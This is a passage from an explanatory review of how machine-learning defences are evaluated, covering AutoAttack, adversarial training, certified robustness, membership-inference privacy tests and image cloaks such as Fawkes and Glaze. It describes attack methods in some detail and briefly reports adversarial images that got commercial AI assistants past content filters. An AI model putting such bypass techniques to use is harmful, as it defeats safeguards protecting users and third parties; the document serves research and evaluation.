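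Three of the four components failed badly against at least one defence, but the DLR version of Auto-PGD was always within 12 percentage points of the best component. One of the thirteen defences in Tramèr's study trains the network with an unusual measure of error. Against it, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. FAB had no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, but Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20%.

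### What a common test makes possible

When each designer tests with a different attack, nobody can tell which defence is best. These results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much a common test can change the defences' ranking.

| Designers | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |
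| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.3% | 0.3% |

The two defences with the highest reported accuracy both fall below Mądry's adversarial training, which was two years older. AutoAttack later became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool can fully evaluate a defence, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Four of the thirteen defences they tested were also in Croce and Hein's study, and they reported that AutoAttack had only partly broken two that they themselves had broken completely. AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, although Croce and Hein tested it on a different network from the one Tramèr and colleagues used. Croce and Hein reduced that figure to 8% by running Square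 Attack for longer. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors, which may reject an image instead of classifying it.

Hand-made attacks are not always stronger than AutoAttack, though. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ME-Net combined with adversarial training to 26%, while Tramèr and colleagues' own attack on a version of that combination had reduced it to 32%. Croce and Hein had to adjust their test for such random defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step and dropping FAB, so the procedure was not quite the same for every defence. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, mentions a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

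### The same attack in different software

A common test also requires everyone to run the same program. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It gives every attack the same limit on computations and records the best image each one finds, whereas many software libraries return only the last.

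AttackBench finds the lowest accuracy to which any of the attacks reduced a network at each budget, then scores each attack by how close it came to these lows across all budgets. An attack that matches them everywhere scores 100%. Auto-PGD, which supplies two of AutoAttack's four parts, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of random starts and the measure of error. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled the labels.

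A designer who used the weaker copy could report an impressive result in good faith, and a reader who saw only the attack's name would not know that the weaker copy had been used. AttackBench can reveal faulty software, but it compares each attack only with the best result among known attacks on existing networks, so a high score is weak evidence of how the attack will do against a new kind of defence.

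### An easy wrong answer

Dummy-class defences, which a group led by Yanyun Wang proposed in 2024, show how a new design can defeat a fixed test. For a task with ten classes, the network has twenty outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. During training, it learns to label unaltered pictures of cats "cat" and altered ones "dummy cat". In use, the program translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct. The designers wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training usually causes. Their design could help because a network can learn to put altered images in a separate class more easily than in the same class as unaltered ones.

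AutoAttack tries to make any other output score higher than the correct one. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". The easiest way to beat "cat" is to raise "dummy cat", which is what the network has learned to do with altered images anyway. By AutoAttack's measure the attack has then succeeded, but the program translates the answer back to "cat" and gets it right. A real success requires some other class to beat both:

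higher of ("cat", "dummy cat") < highest score among the other 18 outputs.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack with this goal. It pushes down the real and dummy scores together and puts more weight on whichever is higher at the time. The weight on the real class is

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−c × (real score − dummy score))),

and the dummy class gets 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of their experiments, a lead of 1 for "cat" gives it 88% of the weight. The balance shifts smoothly as the scores change, which worked better than an abrupt switch.

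On CIFAR-10, the leading dummy-class defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. The new attack reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a longer version that also targeted particular wrong classes reduced it to 29.52%. The new attack needed only three steps to lower accuracy further than AutoAttack had in 4,900. Across three versions of the defence and two datasets, AutoAttack overstated accuracy by 10 to 29 points.

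The defence classifies 88.81% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 83% for an adversarially trained network of a similar type that Croce and Hein had tested. But they had measured 43% accuracy for that network under AutoAttack. The dummy classes seem to have traded robustness for ordinary accuracy, although under AutoAttack they appeared to improve both.

Yu and colleagues write that such defences deliberately exploit the weaknesses of standard tests. Their experiments show that the test failed but cannot show what the designers intended. This can happen without intent. If researchers try many designs and publish the ones that score well on AutoAttack, some will score well because the attack works poorly on them. In Yu's runs, accuracy was 63% under PGD and 73% under a variant using Carlini and Wagner's measure of error. This gap was a warning sign, since Tramèr and colleagues had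 noted that the two attacks normally agree to within a few points and had treated a large gap as a reason to inspect a defence more closely.

A good AutoAttack score shows only that four particular attacks failed. The test is therefore most useful for quickly rejecting weak defences, before somebody works for days on designing attacks against the rest. Such work is scarce, and Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the cycle of proposed and broken defences as ongoing.

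The new attack is itself a fixed test, designed for defences with exactly one dummy for each class. If a designer added two, someone would have to adapt the attack again.

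## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Two kinds of defence have mostly performed as their designers claimed when re-tested. Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked images during training, and its designers report how often the network withstands an attack. Certified defences instead provide a mathematical proof of robustness for each image.

### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started by defining what a robust network should achieve. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the training images small. They replaced the error on each image with the largest error that any permitted change could cause:

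minimise over the parameters θ: average over images x of [ the largest ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) for any change δ within ε ].

The attacker solves the problem inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the one outside. If the largest error were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. The training program uses an attack to approximate that largest error. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the training loop was as follows:

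1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the network's error.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the error on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack the updated network afresh.

The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow range of changes this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. To find out whether PGD was strong enough, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with nearly the same error. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out a rare change that does far more damage.

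Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after normal training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. They released their code and invited others to attack the network. Later re-tests lowered the reported accuracy under attack by only a few points.

### The current record

RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, uses the result of a stronger attack if someone has found one. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An attacker could cause an error on about a fifth of the images that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

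Two published results are higher. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to the leading network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA cut the figure to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.76% on ordinary images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, but its network was not on the April 2026 list.

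Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the leading network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 training set and 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Attacking the images during training makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual.

They also trained many smaller networks to predict what more computing power would achieve. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They concluded that progress depends on better methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains from one such method, which uses a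 diffusion model's internal representations of images in training as well as the synthetic images it generates.

The computing cost of adversarial training is a bigger obstacle for models much larger than an image classifier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that images made with PGD attacks on publicly available image models also misled commercial AI assistants. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a content filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six assistants.

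### Why the ceiling is near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these 2,629 images, and the team judged from their answers that 727 no longer matched their original labels. Some of the 727 showed no clear object. For 39% of them, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

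Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. A change of 8 brightness steps therefore seems to alter what the picture shows in about 7% of this test set, contrary to the usual assumption. Without those images, the record would be 79.49%. The sample was small, with only three labellers, all from the research team. The result may not apply to larger photographs or to attacks on undefended networks, which much smaller changes can fool.

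### A proof from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given image. Exact proofs work only for fairly small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this limit with a method that requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added to every value, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network is trained on noisy images so that it can recognise them.

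Suppose the network labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labelled "cat" cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every change smaller than the certified radius

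R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the network labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat", then p is at least about 0.90, allowing for sampling error. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of size 0.3 would leave at least 75% of the copies labelled "cat", and this guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at a size of 0.64.

A more general formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the second most likely class:

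R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

It gives the same radius when q = 1 − p, the value Cohen and colleagues used in practice. They also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker could change a single value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, but an equal change to every value could be just under 3 steps in a 32-by-32 colour picture and less than half a step in a 224-by-224 colour photograph. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, as the best results on ImageNet at each radius show.

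| L2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate needed about 100,000 noisy copies of the image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 4σ. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

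### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same, but not that it is right. A smoothed network can confidently label a cat "dog" and have a valid certificate for that label. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted only images that were both certified and correctly labelled. Each certificate covers one image, so a new image needs its own.

The proof is exact, but p is an estimate from a random sample. Cohen and colleagues set the sample size and margin so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image.

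The guarantee also applies to the label that would win a vote over unlimited noisy copies of the image. A working system uses a limited number of copies and declines to answer if the vote is too close. An attacker can move the image almost to the edge of the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The system then often gives no answer, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop it from working.

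### What would refute each claim

A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, and a certified accuracy is a lower bound. The designers of one network on RobustBench proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of test images correctly under any change within 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures. However, it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The record reported robust accuracy is much higher, at 73.71%, but has no certified lower bound.

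The two claims also differ in what would prove them wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single adversarial example cannot refute an accuracy figure, because the figure already allows for failures. The record-holding network fails on 2,629 test images, and one more failure would lower its score by 0.01 percentage points. Only an attack that succeeds on many more images would show that the figure is seriously misleading.

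If any altered version of an image within the certified radius gets a different label, that image's certificate is wrong. The cause could be an error in the proof or in the program. Jung and Szyller note that attackers can exploit tiny rounding errors to violate certificates. With randomised smoothing, a certificate could also be wrong by chance, since a 0.1% failure rate allows for about one wrong certificate in 1,000. Several wrong certificates among a few hundred images would suggest a fault rather than chance.

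### Auditing with canaries

Jung and Szyller looked for weak spots by planting canaries, which are training examples that an auditor inserts in order to check later how the model treats them. They borrowed the idea from audits of privacy protections. Their audit has four steps:

1. Use an ordinary network to find training images that a small change would probably push into another class.
2. Give each of these images the label of its second most likely class, such as "dog" for a cat, and train the defended network on the modified data.
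3. Keep the canaries for which the network has learned the false label.
4. Attack each one within the budget and try to restore the original label.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, with canaries making up 1% of the training data. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded on ordinary images | Canaries returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|
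| Mądry's adversarial training | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 64.29% |
| Randomised smoothing | 8.25% | 26.92% |

The three forms of adversarial training had similar robust accuracy, between 49% and 53%, but differed widely on the canaries. With Mądry's method, 61% of the canaries returned to their original label at half the budget. Jung and Szyller see this as evidence of severe weaknesses that can't be seen in an average.

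The comparison probably exaggerates those weaknesses. A canary's false label conflicts with what the network learns from similar images, so the attack only has to restore the correct one. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, attacks on a TRADES network still restored the correct label for 52% of the canaries, and succeeded on 39% of ordinary images. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the relabelling. The audit also requires training a new network, so it can test a training method but not a finished model supplied by someone else.

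The audit's attacks on randomised smoothing, a certified defence, restored about a quarter of the canaries. None of the successful changes was inside the certified radius, so the attacks did not contradict the defence's guarantee. The average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images, so anyone who checked the radius would have known that the guarantee for the canaries was weak. The results were similar for CROWN-IBP, a certified defence that calculates limits on the network's outputs. About 4.6% of its canaries had a radius of zero, which means they had no guarantee.

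### Lost accuracy and changes outside the budget

The record-holder gets 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, so it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. The loss of accuracy looks much smaller in comparison with the undefended network on RobustBench, which gets 94.78% of ordinary images right and none under attack.

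*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary classifiers, because papers on robustness rarely do so. The CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap with networks of the same or a similar design was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, where the budget was only 4/255. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models, but the models with exact matches also showed large losses in accuracy.

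Neither kind of defence can be relied on outside its budget. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Talluri tested ten models from RobustBench under L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 and L∞ budgets and reports that testing with several measures revealed failures that did not show up with only one. Certificates have the same limitation. The standard L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers only some of the changes that AutoAttack can make.

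## Privacy defences and image cloaks

The defences described so far protect a model's owner from people who tamper with its inputs or training data. Privacy defences and image cloaks instead protect the people whose data trains the model. Privacy defences change how the owner trains or runs the model, while image cloaks let people alter their own pictures before posting them. Early tests made both look safer than they were, because tests of privacy defences averaged the results over everyone in the data and tests of cloaks covered only the models that existed at the time.

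### Testing privacy with shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed how an attacker could work out whether a record was in a model's training data from the model's answers alone. Models often give higher probabilities to the correct labels of records they trained on. To learn what this difference looks like, the attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data the attacker chooses. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can train a second classifier to tell members from non-members by the probabilities alone, then apply it to the target's answers.

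Shokri and colleagues attacked models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, where random guessing would give 50%. On Texas hospital records, it was over 70%. Researchers then used accuracy to judge defences as well, and a defence looked good if it brought the attack's accuracy close to 50%.

### Why average accuracy misleads

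Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 people and trains a model on 500 of them. An attacker tries to work out whose records were used. The model's answers let the attacker identify 10 of the 500 with certainty, and the attacker tosses a coin for the other 990 people. The attacker is right about 10 + 495 = 505 people on average, an accuracy of 50.5%. Another attack with a 50.5% chance of being right about each person would have the same accuracy, but the attacker could never be sure about anybody.

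Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make a similar comparison in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They propose measuring the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly names) while keeping the false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly named) at 0.1% or less. In the hospital example, an attacker who names only the 10 exposed people has a true positive rate of 10 ÷ 500, or 2%, with no false positives. The other attack would find about 0.1% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

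The same problem appeared in a real attack, which assumes that a model trained on an image if its error on that image is low. The attack was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 network. But of the 1% of images with the lowest error, which it rated most likely to be training images, only 48% were. It was always right about the 1% with the highest error, which it classified as non-training images.

The attack fails because images differ in difficulty. A network may be confident about an ordinary picture of a ship whether or not it trained on it, but confident about a ship on dry land only if it did. Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) therefore trains shadow models with and without each record. It converts a model's confidence p in the correct label to

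φ = log(p ÷ (1 − p)),

because these values roughly follow a bell curve. It fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it, then compares how likely each curve makes the target's φ.

Suppose φ averages 6 for models trained with the record and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A target model that is 99.3% confident has a φ of 5, which is about 55 times as likely if the record was in its training data as if it was not.

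The table compares LiRA with three older attacks on CIFAR-10. Yeom and colleagues designed the simple attack based on error. Long and colleagues' attack makes confident guesses only about unusual images.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
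| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Of the three older attacks, the one with the lowest accuracy was the most dangerous.

### Measuring the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argued that even this measure is an average, because it gives the share of all members that an attacker can find. They illustrated this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing else. That person has no privacy at all, yet for a dataset D of |D| records, any attack satisfies

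true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1 ÷ |D|.

With 50,000 records, the extra term is only 0.002%, and adding more people makes the defence look even better.

Real data also has a few very exposed records. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk to each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as pictures of people labelled "truck".

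Few researchers can train 20,000 networks for each defence. Aerni and colleagues instead imitated the most exposed record with canaries, which are planted training examples like those in the robustness audit. They trained 64 networks per defence and included each of 500 canaries in the training data of a random half of them. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 non-members to be mistaken for members.

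Canaries have to be chosen carefully. The 500 most exposed images in CIFAR-10 gave a true positive rate of only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few images. Images with random wrong labels came much closer to the worst case, because a network can learn such a label only by memorising it, and learning one doesn't help it learn the others.

### Five defences and a tuned baseline

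Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that had no mathematical guarantee:

- HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones but keeps the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the error below a chosen level.
- SELENA trains many models on different parts of the data. A final model learns to imitate their answers, using for each record only the models that did not train on it.
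- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images, labelled by a model that trained on the real ones.
- Self-supervised learning gets most of its training from images without labels. Its designers did not present it as a privacy defence, but Aerni and colleagues included it to show how a standard attack can miss leaks.

The right attack and canaries depended on the defence. HAMP hides the confidence scores that LiRA needs, so Aerni and colleagues checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. Self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so mislabelled canaries revealed little. Aerni and colleagues instead used out-of-place images from ImageNet and measured how similarly the network represented altered copies of each one. The attacker in this test could see inside the model, so its results are less comparable with the others.

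SELENA's designers proved that its collection of models leaks nothing about a record when queried only on that record. But the final model also learns from the collection's outputs for other records. If a mislabelled image has a near-copy in the data, the wrong label can leak through the output for the copy. The designers thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

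They compared the five with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) The guarantee limits every membership attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Ignoring δ, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of members at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times the false positive rate, which is more than 100% and therefore not useful.

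The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence a training step and adds random noise. Stronger privacy guarantees need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The designers of the five defences had compared them only with versions of DP-SGD that reached at most 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and gave up any meaningful privacy guarantee, with ε above 3,000 in one version and above 100 million in another.

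| Defence | Members found by the usual test | Canaries found by the new test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised learning (two versions) | 5.8%, 2.0% | 40.6%, 65.0% | 88.1%, 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
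| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

The usual test had understated the leakage of the five defences by a factor of 7 to 55. It also ranked them badly. Data-free distillation looked the most private of the five but was one of the least private. Some researchers had argued that this kind of method was private because the synthetic pictures did not look like the real ones.

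DP-SGD leaked far less than the other defences at similar accuracy, even though its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. Near 92% accuracy, however, SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. Aerni and colleagues suspect that a model may have to memorise unusual examples to be that accurate. Their results come from one dataset. They also knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beat LiRA, so a better attack could still reveal more leakage from DP-SGD.

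### Tests since 2024

Some researchers have adopted the new method. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) follows Aerni and colleagues' training set-up, using 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models.

Other papers still use averages. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compares defences by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. By this measure, it finds that a method called RegDrop protects nearly as well as differential privacy, with much better accuracy. But the hospital model that fully exposed 10 people would have an AUC of only 51%. Differential privacy at the ε of 2.38 used in the comparison provably rules out such exposure, while RegDrop has no such proof.

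*DIME* (2026) calls DP-SGD a "complete defense" for image generators because the accuracy of five attacks fell to near chance at ε values of 1, 4 and 10. But the models were trained on 1,000 images, and an attack that exposed 10 of them and guessed the rest would also score near chance. The differential privacy guarantee rules out such an attack at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that researchers have overstated the danger. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models but trained the target models with standard methods to prevent overfitting. These methods made LiRA much weaker and kept the models accurate. They also argue that members are usually a small part of the population an attacker considers. If an attack flags 8.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members, 99% of the people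 it flags are members when half the candidates are members, but only 46% are when one candidate in a hundred is a member.

This matters for an attacker searching a large population, but one who already has reason to suspect a particular person starts with better odds. The reported success rates are also averages over whole datasets, so they do not show that the most exposed records are safe. Jebreel and colleagues do raise a practical difficulty in protecting those records. The set of records that LiRA identified at very low false positive rates changed considerably between training runs, although its overall ranking of records was more stable.

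Removing the exposed records is not a reliable solution either. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes that removing them often exposes other records, which researchers call the privacy onion effect.

Strong privacy guarantees still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In a genomics exercise in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), setting ε to 10 reduced the attack to nearly random guessing, but the model never learned its task properly. With ε = 200, the model was 80% to 85% accurate and the attack's score fell from 53% to 38%. An ε of 200 gives no meaningful guarantee, so the model's owner was relying on the noise as an untested defence, much as Aerni and colleagues had done on purpose.

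### Cloaks for faces

All these defences depend on the model's owner. Someone whose photographs a company collects without permission can't make the company use DP-SGD, but can add an image cloak, a set of small changes, to each picture before posting it. A face-recognition model that trains on the cloaked pictures should learn misleading features and fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. Cloaking is a form of data poisoning, like the attacks on spam filters, but its purpose is to protect the privacy of the person who does it.

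*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. Earlier tests of cloaking had assumed a single round, in which the user alters some pictures, a company trains a model and the researchers measure its errors. In practice, the company can keep the pictures and train new models on them for years.

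The user therefore has to choose the alteration first, without seeing the company's model. The alteration must work against every model the company might later use, because the company needs only one that resists it. If a cloak has an independent 80% chance of surviving each year's new models, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A better cloak cannot protect pictures the company already has, and those pictures remain useful because faces change slowly.

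Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used photographs of 530 celebrities and simulated 20 of them, one at a time, cloaking every picture they had posted. An ordinary recognition model made errors on 55% to 77% of new photographs of the cloaked users, compared with 8% for unprotected users. They then trained a model on examples of the cloaking tools' output, which any company could obtain because the tools are public. This model's error rate was no higher for cloaked users than for everyone else.

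A company could also defeat cloaks by waiting for newer models, even if it knew nothing about cloaks. The original Fawkes fooled only its target model. The April 2021 version caused its own target model to err on every photograph, but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but failed against a model built for the study from OpenAI's CLIP, which was released in the same month as LowKey. When users cloaked half their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the April 2021 version, the newer version's target model had an error rate of only 6%.

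These tests used tidy, aligned photographs and cloaked only one user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But they also helped the users by cloaking all their training pictures. Posting even one unaltered picture greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have some online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that a cloak can leave people worse off if they post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

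Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera, by contrast, moves second, because the company has already chosen its model and the person can adapt to it. This is an evasion attack, and the published attacks that broke image defences show how much moving second helps.

Ben Zhao, who led the work on Fawkes, told UChicago CS, the university's computer science news service, that there might be "short term countermeasures" but that tools like Fawkes would matter in the long run. His colleague Emily Wenger described an arms race. According to Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, she said that some cloaked images had suddenly stopped fooling Microsoft's face-recognition service, for reasons her team did not know. The team released an update that worked again. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this cannot be an arms race, because an update protects only pictures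 that people have yet to post.

### Cloaks for artists

The same Chicago group released Glaze in 2023 to protect artists from style mimicry. A forger can train a general image generator a little further on an artist's pictures and use it to produce new ones in that artist's style. Glaze alters the artist's pictures so that a generator trained on them learns a different style.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained generators on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and produced images for ten prompts. Five people compared each image with one from a generator trained on unprotected art by the same artist. A 50% success rate for the forger would mean the protection made no difference, and a rate near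 zero would mean it worked.

Hönig and colleagues tested four methods of getting round the three protections, and all but one used only ordinary image-processing tools. The best method had a median success rate above 40% against each protection. Even without any attempt to get round Glaze, people preferred 30% of the images generated from protected art, whereas Glaze's own evaluation had implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in how they trained the generator, which an artist can't control.

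In another comparison, the forger could pick the best of the four results for each prompt, and this beat the unprotected baseline for every tool. The comparison favoured the forger because the baseline had only one image per prompt. If each of the five images were equally likely to be the best, one of the forger's four would win about 80% of the time.

Protection varied widely among artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how exposed they were. An average success rate is therefore an incomplete measure of an individual artist's risk, just as average attack accuracy is an incomplete measure of a patient's. The researchers used online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers also matter because they are possible customers.

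Glaze's makers had made a similar criticism of an earlier attack, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported that the attack had little effect for artists who were not already famous historical figures. Hönig and colleagues examined this objection and found that their best method had nearly equal success rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

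The researchers told the toolmakers about their findings before publishing them. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they say protects better than earlier versions, and stressed that the attack's effect varies by style and artist. They had first tested their own implementation of the attack, and acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better images. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 targets their methods, but point out that art protected with earlier versions remains vulnerable and that someone may find a way to bypass the new one.

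The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) describes critical weaknesses in both Glaze and NightShade, a related tool designed to corrupt a generator's training instead of just hiding a style. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that forgers can defeat such protections without a specialised tool.

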